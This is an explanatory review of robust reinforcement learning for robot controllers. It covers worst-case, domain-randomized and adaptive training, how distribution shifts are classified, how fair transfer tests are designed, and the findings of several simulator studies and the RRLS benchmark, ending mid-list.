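# Do robust reinforcement learning methods transfer better under real distribution shift? The empirical evidence

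## What robust reinforcement learning assumes, and what a fair transfer test needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use it to train controllers for walking robots, drones and robot hands. Most of the training takes place in simulation, where falls don't damage the robot. The controller then has to run on a real machine whose weight, friction, motors and sensors differ somewhat from the simulated ones. Robust reinforcement learning is meant to prepare the controller for these differences. The designer specifies a set of environments the controller might meet, and training searches for the controller whose worst result across the set is as good as possible.

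Whether the preparation helps has to be tested separately in two cases. In the first, the real environment lies inside the designer's set or close to its edge, as when a robot is a little heavier than its simulated copy. In the second, the real environment differs in something the designer did not vary, such as sensor delay when the designer varied only weight and friction. The mathematical guarantee covers only environments inside the set, so results from one case are weak evidence about the other.

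### Three objectives

The usual model of the problem is the Markov decision process. It consists of states (for a robot, the positions and speeds of its parts), actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, either from the current state alone or from everything observed so far. Running a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return adds them up:

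R(π, P) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here π is the policy, P stands for the transition probabilities, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Ordinary reinforcement learning works with a single P, the nominal environment, written P₀. The policy it produces is the nominal policy. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explains why this may be unsafe. The return can depend on the transition probabilities in a complicated way, so a policy that does well under an estimate of them may not do well under others, even others close to the estimate. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single P with an uncertainty set U, the collection of environments that the designer considers possible. Domain randomization, a simpler approach that is common in robotics, trains on environments drawn at random from a range. The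 three approaches maximize different things:

- nominal training maximizes R(π, P₀), the return in one environment;
- robust training maximizes the minimum of R(π, P) over all P in U;
- domain randomization maximizes the average of R(π, P) over the environments it draws.

An optimal robust policy is guaranteed only to have the highest worst-case return of any policy over U. This guarantee is limited to the environments in U, and the policy may still have a lower return than the nominal policy in most of them.

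Designers define the set of environments in two main ways. One is to give ranges for physical quantities, such as a friction coefficient between 0.1 and 3. The other, distributionally robust reinforcement learning, includes every transition distribution within a chosen statistical distance, called the radius, of the nominal one. In the formulation in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025), a radius of zero gives the ordinary problem, and a larger radius includes more environments, so it can lower the guaranteed return but cannot raise it.

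Domain randomization varies training conditions widely in the hope that the real world will fall within the range, while robust methods train for the worst dynamics in a set fixed beforehand (*Learning When to Stop*, 2026). Widening either the range or the set has a downside. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, warns that very wide ranges can make a policy overcautious even on the nominal robot.

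Finding the exact worst environment for every candidate policy is rarely feasible on a simulated robot. Adversarial training approximates it by having a second learner, or an optimization procedure, pick harmful disturbances within fixed limits while the policy learns to withstand them. In Grand-Clément's basic model, the adversary picks one environment before the run begins and keeps it. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) also describes a version in which the adversary chooses again at every step, after seeing the state and the action. The two versions agree when the set of possible environments lets the probabilities for each state and action vary independently. They differ for a robot of unknown but constant weight, because an adversary that chooses at every step can make the torso heavy at one moment and light at the next. A policy trained against that adversary prepares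 for conditions harsher than any single environment in the set.

Adaptive policies instead infer the current environment from recent experience and adjust to it. Grand-Clément gives a small example of how much this can help. From a starting state, one of two actions leads to a good state with a reward of 1 and the other to a bad state with a reward of 0, after which the process returns to the start. Which action is good depends on which of two environments the adversary has picked. A policy that ignores the past can do no better in the worst case than choose at random every time. A policy with memory chooses at random once, observes the result, and chooses correctly from then on. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the worst-case return is about 2.4 without memory and 4.3 with it. The example favors memory because one observation is enough to identify the environment, which then stays the same.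 A robot on unfamiliar ground may need many steps to estimate friction, and may fall during them.

### Two gaits and a late sensor

A small example shows how the objectives differ. A robot has two gaits. Its designer thinks the ground may be normal or slippery, so the uncertainty set contains only those two environments. The table below gives each gait's returns. The last column is for a change the designer did not foresee, a sensor delay on normal ground.

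| Gait | Normal ground | Slippery ground | Lowest in the set | Average over the set | Sensor delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Slow | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.5 | 3 |

Nominal training uses only normal ground, so it selects the fast gait, which returns 10 there against 7 for the slow one. Robust training selects the slow gait because its lowest return is 6, against 2 for the fast one. Domain randomization with equal weights also selects the slow gait, whose average return is 6.5 against 6. If normal ground made up more than four sevenths of the draws, the fast gait would have the higher average, so the result of domain randomization depends on the frequencies as well as the range. The robust choice does not depend on the frequencies. An adaptive policy that could identify the ground in its first few steps would do better than either fixed gait, with returns close to 10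 on normal ground and close to 6 on slippery ground.

Now the sensor readings start arriving late. Suppose the slow gait stays upright through constant small corrections, which need fresh readings, while the fast gait relies more on momentum. The fast gait earns 8 and the slow gait 3. The robust policy, which was better by 4 points on slippery ground, is now worse by 5. Nothing went wrong in its training, and it still has the best worst case over the two environments in the set. The numbers are fictitious and are not evidence about real robots. They show only that the guarantee doesn't apply outside the set, where either policy can do better.

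### Shifts in degree and shifts in kind

A shift in degree occurs when a quantity that varied during training takes a value at test time that training did not include. If the simulator sampled friction between 0.5 and 1.0, a floor with friction 0.3 is a shift in degree. A shift in kind is a change at test time in something the uncertainty set did not vary, such as the sensor delay above.

There is some reason to expect better results from the milder shifts in degree. For models with finitely many states and actions, Grand-Clément proves that a policy's return varies continuously with the transition probabilities. Its return just past the edge of the set should therefore be close to its return at the edge. Continuity doesn't determine how far past the edge this holds, and a small change in friction can make a stable walking robot fall. Distributionally robust methods make the distinction between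 shifts in degree and shifts in kind somewhat less clear. A set that admits all nearby transition distributions covers small changes in dynamics whatever their physical cause, so it may cover an unexpected payload even if the designer never thought of payloads. A change in the sensors is still a shift in kind for these methods.

To say what changed in a test, it helps to have a list of the things that can. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, derive one by splitting a single step of interaction into its parts. With s for the state, o for the observation, a for the action, s′ for the next state and r for the reward, the probability of a whole step is

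p(s) × p(o | s) × p(a | s, o) × p(s′ | s, a) × p(r | s, a, s′)

and each factor is a place where training and testing can differ:

- the initial state, meaning where the robot and the objects around it start, including scenery that stays the same throughout a run;
- the observation mechanism, which turns a state into sensor readings, and which changes when someone moves a camera or a sensor grows noisy;
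- the policy implementation, which turns a finished policy into actions, and which changes when cheaper hardware rounds its numbers more coarsely;
- the transition dynamics, which decide what happens next and depend on mass, friction, wind and the like;
- the reward mechanism, which scores what happened.

Noise added to a motor command counts as a change in dynamics, because the policy chose its action before the noise arrived. Repainting the background changes the initial state, while a lamp that moves during the run changes the dynamics. The classification also separates changes between training and testing from changes that occur while the agent is still learning. Sim-to-real transfer, in which a policy trained in simulation runs on a physical system without further training, is a change between training and testing. A policy with memory may still adapt during such a test, as long as its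 trained parameters stay fixed.

The basic robust Markov decision process allows for uncertainty in only one of these five components, the transition dynamics, so a change in any of the others is a shift in kind for it. Shifts in kind can also occur within a component. Friction and payload are both part of the dynamics, but an uncertainty set that varies only friction contains no information about payloads. Wibowo and colleagues similarly conclude, from published benchmark scores and their own experiments, that success under one tested change does not establish success under another, even when both are in the same component. A claim that a method is "robust to distribution shift" therefore means little unless it specifies the shift.

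### Comparing policies fairly

When a robustly trained policy still works after its environment changes, the robust training may not be the reason. To show that it is, an experiment must also test policies trained without robust methods under the same change.

A robust method should be compared with a nominal policy trained by a well-tuned ordinary algorithm. If researchers spend weeks tuning the robust method but run the ordinary algorithm on its default settings, the tuning may account for the whole difference in performance. The choice of ordinary algorithm also matters. Zouitine and colleagues point out that soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm, is already somewhat robust because it rewards some randomness in the policy's actions.

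Outperforming a well-tuned nominal policy does not show that a robust method's worst-case objective helped. Many robust methods sample environments from across the whole uncertainty set during training, so their policies train on hundreds of combinations of mass and friction, while the nominal policy trains on one. That variety alone may explain the benefit. A domain randomization policy trained with the same simulator, ranges and number of steps can test this, because it has the same variety without the worst-case objective. Robust methods also differ from one another in simulator access. Zouitine and colleagues distinguish algorithms that learn only from the nominal environment from those that can sample the entire set, and report that the former perform worse because they cannot use the extra data. A comparison between the two groups therefore partly measures the difference in simulator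 access.

Researchers should choose the test changes before seeing any results, and at least some should be held-out perturbations, which are changes that appear only in testing. The standard test in *RRLS* uses an even grid over the same parameter ranges as training. This is a sound way to check whether a method works within its uncertainty set, but it doesn't test shifts in kind. Lee recommends testing on parameters, sensor conditions and delays that training left out. The radius of the uncertainty set should also be chosen before seeing test results. A designer who tries ten radii and keeps the one that scores best on the test has fitted the uncertainty set to the test, so the changes no longer count as held out.

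Results should include both a worst-case score (the lowest return over a stated set of test environments) and an average score (the mean return over the same set), because each favours the methods that optimize it. A policy can raise its worst-case score by moving cautiously everywhere, and the average shows how much return it loses by doing so. A policy can also have a high average even if the robot always falls in one environment. The worst-case score needs some care because it is the lowest of many noisy estimates. With only a few runs per environment, bad luck in one environment can determine the score. The score also depends on the choice of environments, since adding more can lower the minimum but never raise it.

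Wibowo and colleagues also ask for a reference run with no shift in the same set-up, because without one we can't measure how much performance a policy lost. That loss should be reported alongside the policy's scores, since a policy that earns 1 point in every environment loses nothing under any shift but is useless in all of them.

Last, the experiment needs enough random seeds. A seed determines the random events in one training run, and two runs of the same algorithm with different seeds can produce policies of very different quality. Running more test episodes on one trained policy measures that policy more precisely but gives no information about how another training run would turn out. Zouitine and colleagues used ten seeds per method, more than is practical in many robotics experiments, and still found too much variation in many environments to draw statistical conclusions.

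### The physical robot as a test

All these conditions are easiest to meet in a simulator, where an experimenter can change friction alone and repeat the run exactly. But simulated test environments share most of their construction with the training environment. Changing the mass of a simulated leg does not change the contact model, the motor model or the numerical method. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) note in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that a policy can reach a high return in simulation by exploiting modelling errors and corner cases. A policy that exploits a flaw in the contact model may well keep that advantage at every mass and friction tested in simulation and lose it on a real floor.

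Testing on a physical robot removes the flaws that simulators share and introduces many changes at once. Aljalbout and colleagues describe the reality gap as a large collection of smaller gaps in dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design. Battery voltage drops under load, so a motor delivers less torque during a fast movement than it did in simulation. Materials deform on contact, joints have play, and parts wear and heat up. Few uncertainty sets include more than a handful of these effects. Hardware therefore exposes a method to kinds of shift that nobody selected, which makes it the stronger test of transfer.

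It is also much harder to interpret, because the experimenter usually does not know which of the five components differs from the simulator, or by how much. Wibowo and colleagues hold that results from such a setting cannot support a claim about robustness to any particular source of change, and they give a simple example of how changes can hide one another. Suppose an agent starts 70 percent of its runs on the left, with a camera that works correctly. Later it starts only 30 percent of them there, and the camera has become mirrored. The agent sees "left" 70 percent of the time in both cases, although two components have changed. On real hardware, the simulator may also have been accurate enough for any competent policy to transfer, which can only be ruled out by testing a nominal policy on the same robot.

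The same robot can also perform differently from one day to the next. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy trained by imitation of human demonstrations. It succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from a fixed group of starting positions. After the laboratory was reorganized, the same policy failed in all 8 runs from the same positions. If the 13 successes had been spread at random over the 28 runs, the chance of the last 8 all being failures would be about 1 in 480, so something in the room had almost certainly changed. If the researchers had tested one method before the reorganization and a rival after it, the rival would have looked much worse even if it was just as good.

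They recommend that researchers write down what counts as success before the first run, match the starting conditions with image overlays or marks in the scene, and alternate the policies within one session so that the scorer does not know which one is running. These steps control much of the drift, but small samples remain a problem. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), practical limits often hold evaluations of robot manipulation to between 10 and 60 trials, and researchers often do not report whether their comparisons are statistically valid. Ten trials per policy can distinguish only policies with very different success rates. If one policy succeeds 8 times and the other 5, two equally good policies with a success rate near 50% would show a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time.

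*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, reports that one team used a rule of 50 hardware runs and 200 simulated runs for each task, policy and condition, and notes that the team chose these numbers without deriving them. Scoring partial progress reduces the number of trials needed. In one comparison in the survey, a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish took 18 with a continuous score. Distance walked before a fall is one such score, and it can distinguish two policies that both fail to finish the course.

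## Two early simulator studies that disagreed

Two research groups tested robust training in simulation in 2018 and 2019 and came to opposite conclusions. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) found that ordinary algorithms trained on varied environments generalized better overall than two methods designed to generalize. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019) found that worst-case training beat ordinary training on all nine tasks, and beat domain randomization on the two tasks where the two were compared. Later benchmarks such as *RRLS* have revisited the question with methods that neither group tested, including RARL, in which a second learner pushes the robot off balance, and M2TD3, which searches for the worst physical parameters during training. Much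 of the early disagreement comes from how the two groups set up their comparisons.

### Fixed, random and extreme environments

Packer and colleagues used six simulated tasks. Four are classic control problems: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), driving a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) and holding a single pendulum upright (Pendulum). The other two are walking robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Each task has two or three adjustable physical parameters and comes in three versions:

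- in the fixed version, every parameter keeps its default value;
- in the random version, each new episode (one run of the task from start to finish) draws every parameter from a range around the default;
- in the extreme version, each episode draws every parameter from two intervals just outside that range, one below it and one above.

For HalfCheetah, joint friction is 0.8 in the fixed version, between 0.5 and 1.1 in the random version, and either 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 in the extreme version. Motor power and torso density vary in the same way, so in the extreme version all three parameters fall outside their random ranges at once. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the fixed version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one.

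They trained every algorithm on each version and tested it on each version, which makes nine combinations. The score is the success rate, the percentage of test episodes in which the policy reaches a set goal, such as walking 20 metres. They preferred this to the return because a heavier torso raises the energy cost of walking and so lowers the reward, even if the robot walks just as far. Three figures summarize the nine success rates:

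- default is the rate for training and testing on the fixed version;
- interpolation is the rate for training and testing on the random version;
- extrapolation is the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of three rates: fixed to random, fixed to extreme, and random to extreme.

An ordinary algorithm trained on the random version is doing domain randomization. The interpolation figure therefore compares the specialized methods with domain randomization over the same ranges, which is the right control for the worst-case objective. The extrapolation figure is harder to interpret because two of its three parts come from policies trained on the fixed version, where a robust method has no set of environments to prepare for. The third part is the rate for policies trained on the random version and tested on the extreme one. Only this rate tests whether robust training helps outside the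 range of environments seen in training, and the published summary scores do not report it separately.

The comparison was careful in other respects. Packer and colleagues tuned every algorithm by grid search and chose the settings that did best on the training version, so the harder test environments played no part in tuning. They trained each policy for 15,000 episodes and then tested it on 1,000. They repeated the whole search five times with new random seeds, which gave 49,410 pairings of a trained policy with a test.

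### How EPOpt and RL² work

The two ordinary algorithms were A2C and PPO. Both improve a policy by raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected, and PPO also limits how much one update can change the policy. Packer and colleagues combined each with a robust method from *EPOpt* (2016) and an adaptive method from *RL²* (2016).

EPOpt maximizes the average return over the worst fraction ε of environments. When ε is 1, this is the same objective as domain randomization, and as ε shrinks towards 0, it approaches the worst-case objective. In each round of training, the algorithm runs 100 episodes, each in a newly drawn environment, and updates the policy using only the fraction ε with the lowest total reward. Packer and colleagues set ε to 1 for the first 100 rounds and to 0.1 afterwards. The first 10,000 of the 15,000 training episodes were therefore ordinary domain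 randomization, and the algorithm learned from only 500 of the last 5,000. The ranking is also imprecise, because an episode can score badly due to an unlucky start as well as a difficult environment.

RL² trains a policy with memory, using a recurrent neural network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. The network receives the current state of the task, the previous action and reward, and a signal for whether an episode has just ended. Its internal state persists across two episodes in the same environment, and training maximizes the reward over both, so the policy can gain by using the first episode to learn how the environment behaves. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as learning at two speeds, in which training changes the network's weights slowly while the internal state adapts quickly to the current environment. Packer and colleagues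 scored only the second episode, after the policy had a chance to adapt.

### The scores behind the finding

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the six tasks and five repetitions. "Feed-forward" means a network without memory.

| Algorithm | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | feed-forward | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| A2C | recurrent | 81.3 | 72.2 | 60.8 |
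| PPO | feed-forward | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| PPO | recurrent | 26.5 | 41.0 | 21.6 |
| EPOpt with A2C | feed-forward | 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.4 |
| EPOpt with A2C | recurrent | 9.9 | 20.9 | 5.4 |
| EPOpt with PPO | feed-forward | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |
| EPOpt with PPO | recurrent | 5.5 | 15.4 | 10.0 |
| RL² with A2C | recurrent | 45.8 | 46.3 | 33.5 |
| RL² with PPO | recurrent | 22.2 | 29.9 | 21.4 |

Averaged over their four rows, the ordinary algorithms score 65% on interpolation and 49% on extrapolation, against 32% and 19% for EPOpt. This supports Packer and colleagues' conclusion. But EPOpt with PPO and a feed-forward network has the highest interpolation score in the table. It beats the best ordinary combination by 8.5 points, more than twice the standard error (the typical error from having only five repetitions). On extrapolation, it trails the best ordinary combination by 4.5 points, only about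 one and a half times the standard error. EPOpt could therefore work very well, but it did so in only one combination out of four.

With the other three combinations of algorithm and network, EPOpt mostly failed to learn the tasks. With A2C and a feed-forward network, it succeeded in only 2.5% of episodes even when training and testing both used the fixed version. A policy that can't do the task in its own training environment can't be used to test whether worst-case training transfers. A likely cause of the failures is that EPOpt makes too few updates. Ordinary A2C updates its policy every 5 to 15 steps, whereas EPOpt waits for 100 complete episodes and so completes only 150 rounds during training. PPO usually takes many learning steps from each batch of data and A2C takes only one, which would explain why EPOpt worked better with PPO. With the recurrent network, PPO had trouble learning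 even without EPOpt.

The scores for each task show where EPOpt helped PPO, using feed-forward networks in both cases.

| Task | Actions | Interpolation, PPO | Interpolation, EPOpt with PPO | Extrapolation, PPO | Extrapolation, EPOpt with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | continuous | 31.8 | 77.3 | 0.0 | 54.7 |
| Hopper | continuous | 39.7 | 80.8 | 10.4 | 21.4 |
| HalfCheetah | continuous | 95.0 | 99.3 | 38.5 | 53.4 |
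| CartPole | discrete | 100.0 | 99.5 | 86.2 | 73.6 |
| Acrobot | discrete | 72.8 | 69.2 | 64.9 | 65.1 |
| MountainCar | discrete | 84.1 | 84.9 | 90.2 | 87.4 |

EPOpt improved on PPO in all three tasks with continuous actions, where the policy chooses how much force to apply, but made little difference or did harm in tasks where the policy picks from a few set actions. Pendulum and Hopper account for nearly all of the average gain in interpolation. The Pendulum gain is partly due to a weak baseline, because PPO never solved that task even in the fixed version, while plain A2C almost always did. Without Pendulum, EPOpt's average advantage over PPO falls from 14.6 points to 8.4 on interpolation and from 10.9 to 2.1 on extrapolation. Hopper is better evidence because PPO did learn it in the fixed version, although EPOpt's interpolation rate there had a standard deviation of 29 points across the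 five repetitions.

RL² did poorly for a similar reason to EPOpt with A2C. Combined with A2C, it reached 46% on interpolation, compared with 72% for A2C using an ordinary recurrent network. The rate rose to 65% when Packer and colleagues reset the memory after every episode, and fell to 41% when they kept it for five episodes. The long sequences seem to have made training harder without teaching the network to use what it had observed. In Pendulum, where RL² with A2C learned the task, it reached 99.8% on interpolation and 81.8% on extrapolation, about the same as recurrent A2C. These results show that this form of adaptation was hard to train in 2018, but they are weak evidence about adaptive policies in general, which other researchers have since run successfully on physical robots.

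In MountainCar, several algorithms scored higher on extrapolation than on interpolation. Packer and colleagues found that the extreme version contains many easy cases, in which a strong push gets the car up the hill in a few steps. Settings further from the training range are therefore not necessarily harder.

HalfCheetah policies trained on the random and extreme versions leaned forward and took shorter, stiffer steps than those trained on the fixed version. This gait was slower, but the robot could recover after falling on its face. These policies were trained with plain A2C and PPO, so varied training was enough to produce cautious movement without a worst-case objective.

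### Robust MPO: changing the learning target

Mankowitz and colleagues built the worst case into each learning step instead of selecting bad episodes afterwards. They started from MPO (maximum a posteriori policy optimization), which trains a policy together with a critic. The critic, written Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. After each step, ordinary training moves the estimate towards a target:

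target = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy would take there, and γ is the discount factor. The robust version uses three simulators that differ in one physical parameter, such as the length of a pole. From the same state and action, each simulator produces its own next state, and the target uses the one with the lowest estimate:

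robust target = r + γ × the lowest of Q(s′₁, a′₁), Q(s′₂, a′₂) and Q(s′₃, a′₃)

A milder variant, soft-robust MPO, uses the average of the three estimates in place of the lowest.

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the critic values the next state at 80 in the nominal simulator and at 70 and 40 in the other two. The ordinary target is then about 80, the soft-robust target about 64 and the robust target about 41. The robust target therefore gives a low value to an action that works very well with a short pole but fails badly with a long one, and the policy learns to avoid it.

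During training, the agent acts in the nominal simulator and uses the other two only to compute targets. Because the lowest value can come from a different simulator at each step, the robust agent in effect trains against an adversary that can change the pole's length at any moment.

The nine tasks came from the DeepMind control suite, a standard collection of simulated control problems with continuous actions. They were Acrobot, two Cartpole tasks, Cheetah, two Hopper tasks, Pendulum and two Walker tasks. For each task, Mankowitz and colleagues varied a single parameter, choosing three values for the uncertainty set and three others for testing. For the two-legged Walker, the set contained thigh lengths of 0.225, 0.2375 and 0.25 m, and the tests used 0.35, 0.375 and 0.4 m, so the test thighs were 40 to 60 percent longer than the longest in training. All but three of the 27 test values lay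 outside the range of the set. Two of those three were in the task of swinging up a pole on a cart, where the set contained pole lengths of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.7 m and the tests used 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 m.

Each agent trained for 30,000 episodes, and the group repeated each experiment five times. Robust MPO had a higher average reward than nominal MPO on all nine tasks. Soft-robust MPO beat nominal MPO on every task except Cheetah but did not outperform robust MPO. The group also tested Cartpole and Pendulum in the nominal environment, where both robust versions remained competitive, so robust training seems to have done little harm to performance there. Five repetitions are few, but random seeds are unlikely to explain robust MPO's advantage on all nine tasks.

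The nominal value was always the smallest in the set. In most tasks the test values were larger still, so the set extended from the nominal environment towards the tests. In Cheetah it extended away from them. The set had torso lengths of 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5 m, and the tests used 0.3, 0.325 and 0.35 m, so the nominal torso was the closest to the tests. Robust MPO still did better than nominal MPO, which suggests that worst-case training can produce a generally more cautious gait. The soft-robust agent, which averages over the set, lost its advantage.

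### Was it the worst case, or just more data?

Robust MPO uses three possible next states for every one that nominal MPO uses. Mankowitz and colleagues used Cartpole Balance and Pendulum Swingup to test two simpler explanations for robust MPO's success.

To check whether the amount of data mattered, they trained the nominal agent for three times as many episodes. It did not improve, and sometimes got worse, which they attribute to overfitting to the nominal simulator. This rules out the amount of experience as the explanation on these two tasks, but the variety of experience could still be the explanation, since all the extra episodes came from one environment.

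A comparison agent got variety in training through domain randomization. Three copies of it each acted in a different one of the three simulators from the robust agent's set, and training averaged their errors. Both robust and soft-robust MPO did significantly better than this agent on the test values.

The soft-robust result makes it harder to credit the worst-case objective with the whole gain, because soft-robust MPO also averages. For a given state and action, let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be the targets from the three simulators and ȳ their mean. Then

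average of (yᵢ − Q)² = (ȳ − Q)² + the variance of the targets

The targets stay fixed during an update, so the variance term does not depend on Q. Domain randomization, which minimizes the left side, therefore pulls the critic in the same direction as soft-robust MPO, which minimizes the first term on the right. The two agents differ instead in how they collect data and compute targets. The soft-robust agent collects its data in the nominal simulator and computes all three targets for every step, while each copy in the domain randomization agent visits different states and gets one target per step. Either difference could affect learning. Robust MPO collects data and computes targets in the same way as the soft-robust agent, so some of its lead over domain randomization may come from how it uses the simulators rather than from optimizing for the worst case.

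### Moving the uncertainty set towards the tests

The most informative experiment varied the uncertainty set and held the tests constant. In Pendulum Swingup, an arm hangs down and the policy must swing it up and keep it there. The original set contained arms of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 m, and the test arms were 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 m long. Mankowitz and colleagues kept the first two training values and moved the third to 1.3, then 1.4, then 2.0 m, retraining the agent each time. Performance on the test arms rose as the third value approached their lengths. (The group describes these values as lengths, but its list of settings gives the main pendulum set as ball masses of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 kg.)

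When the third value was 1.3 or 1.4 m, every test arm was longer than the training arms, which is a shift in degree. When it was 2.0 m, the test arms were within the training range, although none of the three training simulators used those lengths. The gain from robust training depended heavily on how well the designer had guessed the test conditions. An agent trained for 1.2 m performed worse at 1.6 m than one trained for 1.4 m, even though both had trained against the worst case in their sets.

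A similar experiment on Cartpole Balance shows that the set can also extend too far. The test poles were 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3 m long. Robust and soft-robust agents were near optimal when the longest training pole was close to these lengths, but performed worse when it was 3.5 m. Mankowitz and colleagues suggest that the agent had learned to handle poles far from the test lengths. Agents trained with the 3.5 m pole still did significantly better than the nominal agent.

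They also varied which environment in the set was the nominal one. The nominal agent did better when its single training environment was closer to the test environments. On Cartpole, with the middle or largest value as nominal, it did about as well as the robust agents. On Pendulum, the middle value was still far from the test values, and the robust agent still did clearly better. Calibrating a simulator closely to the real system can therefore remove most of the benefit of robust training, at least for changes in one parameter.

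### What the conference version added

Mankowitz and colleagues published a revised version with a stronger domain randomization control at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2020. On Pendulum, they used 100 environments for domain randomization instead of three. They report that its performance improved but still did not exceed that of robust MPO with three. This makes it less likely that domain randomization lost only because three environments were too few, though the test covers a single task.

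The pendulum experiment appears again with slightly different training lengths. The original set is now 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4 m, and the variants replace the third length with 1.2, 1.3 or 2.0 m. The test lengths and the conclusion are the same. The main pendulum comparison also uses 1.4 m instead of 1.2 m as its longest training length, which is closer to the test lengths and makes the task easier for the robust agent than in the first version.

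In a new task, a simulated Shadow Hand, a robot hand with 20 controlled movements, had to turn a cube to a given orientation. The cubes in the uncertainty set had half-widths of 25, 22 and 20 mm, and the test cubes 21, 18 and 15 mm. Over five repetitions of 6,000 episodes, robust MPO did better than nominal MPO, especially with the smaller cubes. The result shows that the method works on a much more complicated system than a pendulum, though still in simulation and with a change in only one known parameter.

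The revised version also drops the assumption that the designer has an exact simulator for every environment in the set. Mankowitz and colleagues generated datasets of 100 to one million points from pendulums of different masses and poles of different lengths, trained a predictive model on each dataset, and used these models as the uncertainty set. Models trained on little data were too inaccurate to help. With more data, the agent did better than one using the exact simulators, particularly under large test changes, and with the most data the two were equal. They suggest that small errors in the models act as extra disturbances around the correct next state. If so, an uncertainty set with some random error may protect against changes that the designer's set of exact simulators leaves out.

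### Why the two groups disagreed

The main comparisons were about different questions. The ordinary algorithms that did well in Packer and colleagues' study had trained on the random version, with thousands of parameter combinations, whereas the nominal agent that lost on nine tasks in Mankowitz and colleagues' study had trained in one environment. Domain randomization could quite possibly be as good as a robust method, with both better than nominal training.

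The results conflict only where both groups compared robust training with domain randomization, and there the conflict is smaller than it appears from their main conclusions. Mankowitz and colleagues used nine tasks, all with continuous actions. On the three continuous-action tasks in the other study, EPOpt with PPO and a feed-forward network also outscored PPO trained on the same random environments. The contrary evidence comes from tasks with discrete actions, from recurrent networks and from A2C. Mankowitz and colleagues found that the robust target also helped a second algorithm, stochastic value gradients, but that algorithm learns the same kind of critic as MPO.

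The two robust methods also use experience very differently. In the last third of training, EPOpt learns from only a tenth of its episodes. Robust MPO learns from every step and gets three next states from each one, which requires simulators that can start from any state the agent reaches. EPOpt only needs to draw a new environment for each episode. A better result for robust MPO may therefore partly reflect its greater access to the simulators.

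Domain randomization was at a disadvantage in the second study. Packer and colleagues drew two or three parameters from continuous ranges, which gives a policy many intermediate cases to learn from. In the first version of the second study, domain randomization used only three values of one parameter.

Both groups chose their test values by hand. Packer and colleagues evaluated methods that others had invented, using extreme environments on both sides of the training range. Mankowitz and colleagues tested their own method. They chose both the uncertainty set and the test values, and usually placed the tests on the side towards which the set extended. They state that they put the nominal environment at the small end to bring out the strengths of the robust policies. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but it means the size of the advantage is a poor guide to what a designer would see without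 knowing the direction of the change in advance.

The scoring also mattered. The success rate is an average, which puts EPOpt at a disadvantage because it optimizes only for the worst environments. Mankowitz and colleagues reported results for each test value separately, so a weak result in the hardest environment would have been visible.

Neither study tested its robustly trained policies on a kind of change that was absent from training, such as sensor delay or an added payload. One trained an agent on three pole lengths and tested it on others. The other trained a policy on random values of friction, power and density, then tested it on more extreme values of the same three parameters.

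In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) trained 12 policies per setting on five simulated tasks. They trained some policies with randomly varied dynamics (mass and, depending on the task, friction, gravity and wind), then tested them with noise in their sensor readings or motor commands. Varying the dynamics often helped policies handle this noise, which was absent from training, but it helped less reliably with changes in the dynamics themselves. On the Walker2d task, under the largest test change in dynamics, policies trained with variation earned an average return of 2,468, compared with 2,462 for those trained without it. Without any test change, they earned 3,418 and 3,725, respectively.

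Zhao and colleagues also trained policies against adversarial disturbances to their sensor readings. These policies sometimes did better than plain PPO but often did worse. The best results came from policies that had a smaller network (16 units per layer instead of 64) or were trained with a bonus for keeping some randomness in their actions. Neither change uses an uncertainty set, so a robust method that has only been shown to beat standard PPO may not beat a simpler way of preventing overfitting.

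## RRLS: five algorithms on one set of masses and frictions

The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS; Zouitine et al., 2024) compares nominal training, domain randomization and three robust methods (M2TD3, RARL and NR-MDP) on the same tasks and the same grid of changed masses and frictions. M2TD3 had the best worst-case scores overall, and domain randomization had the best average scores. Compared with nominal training, RARL improved the worst case a little but lowered the average, and NR-MDP did worse on both. RARL and NR-MDP may have done badly because they were trained against a different kind of disturbance from the one in the test, or because they are harder to train.

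### Tasks and ranges

RRLS has six tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator widely used in robotics research. Ant (four legs), HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker have to move forward. HumanoidStandup starts with a humanoid lying on the floor, and InvertedPendulum is a cart that balances a pole. Each task has uncertainty sets with one or more unknown physical parameters, up to three in every task but the pendulum. Hopper's largest set varies:

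- ground friction from 0.1 to 3.0 (nominal value 1.0);
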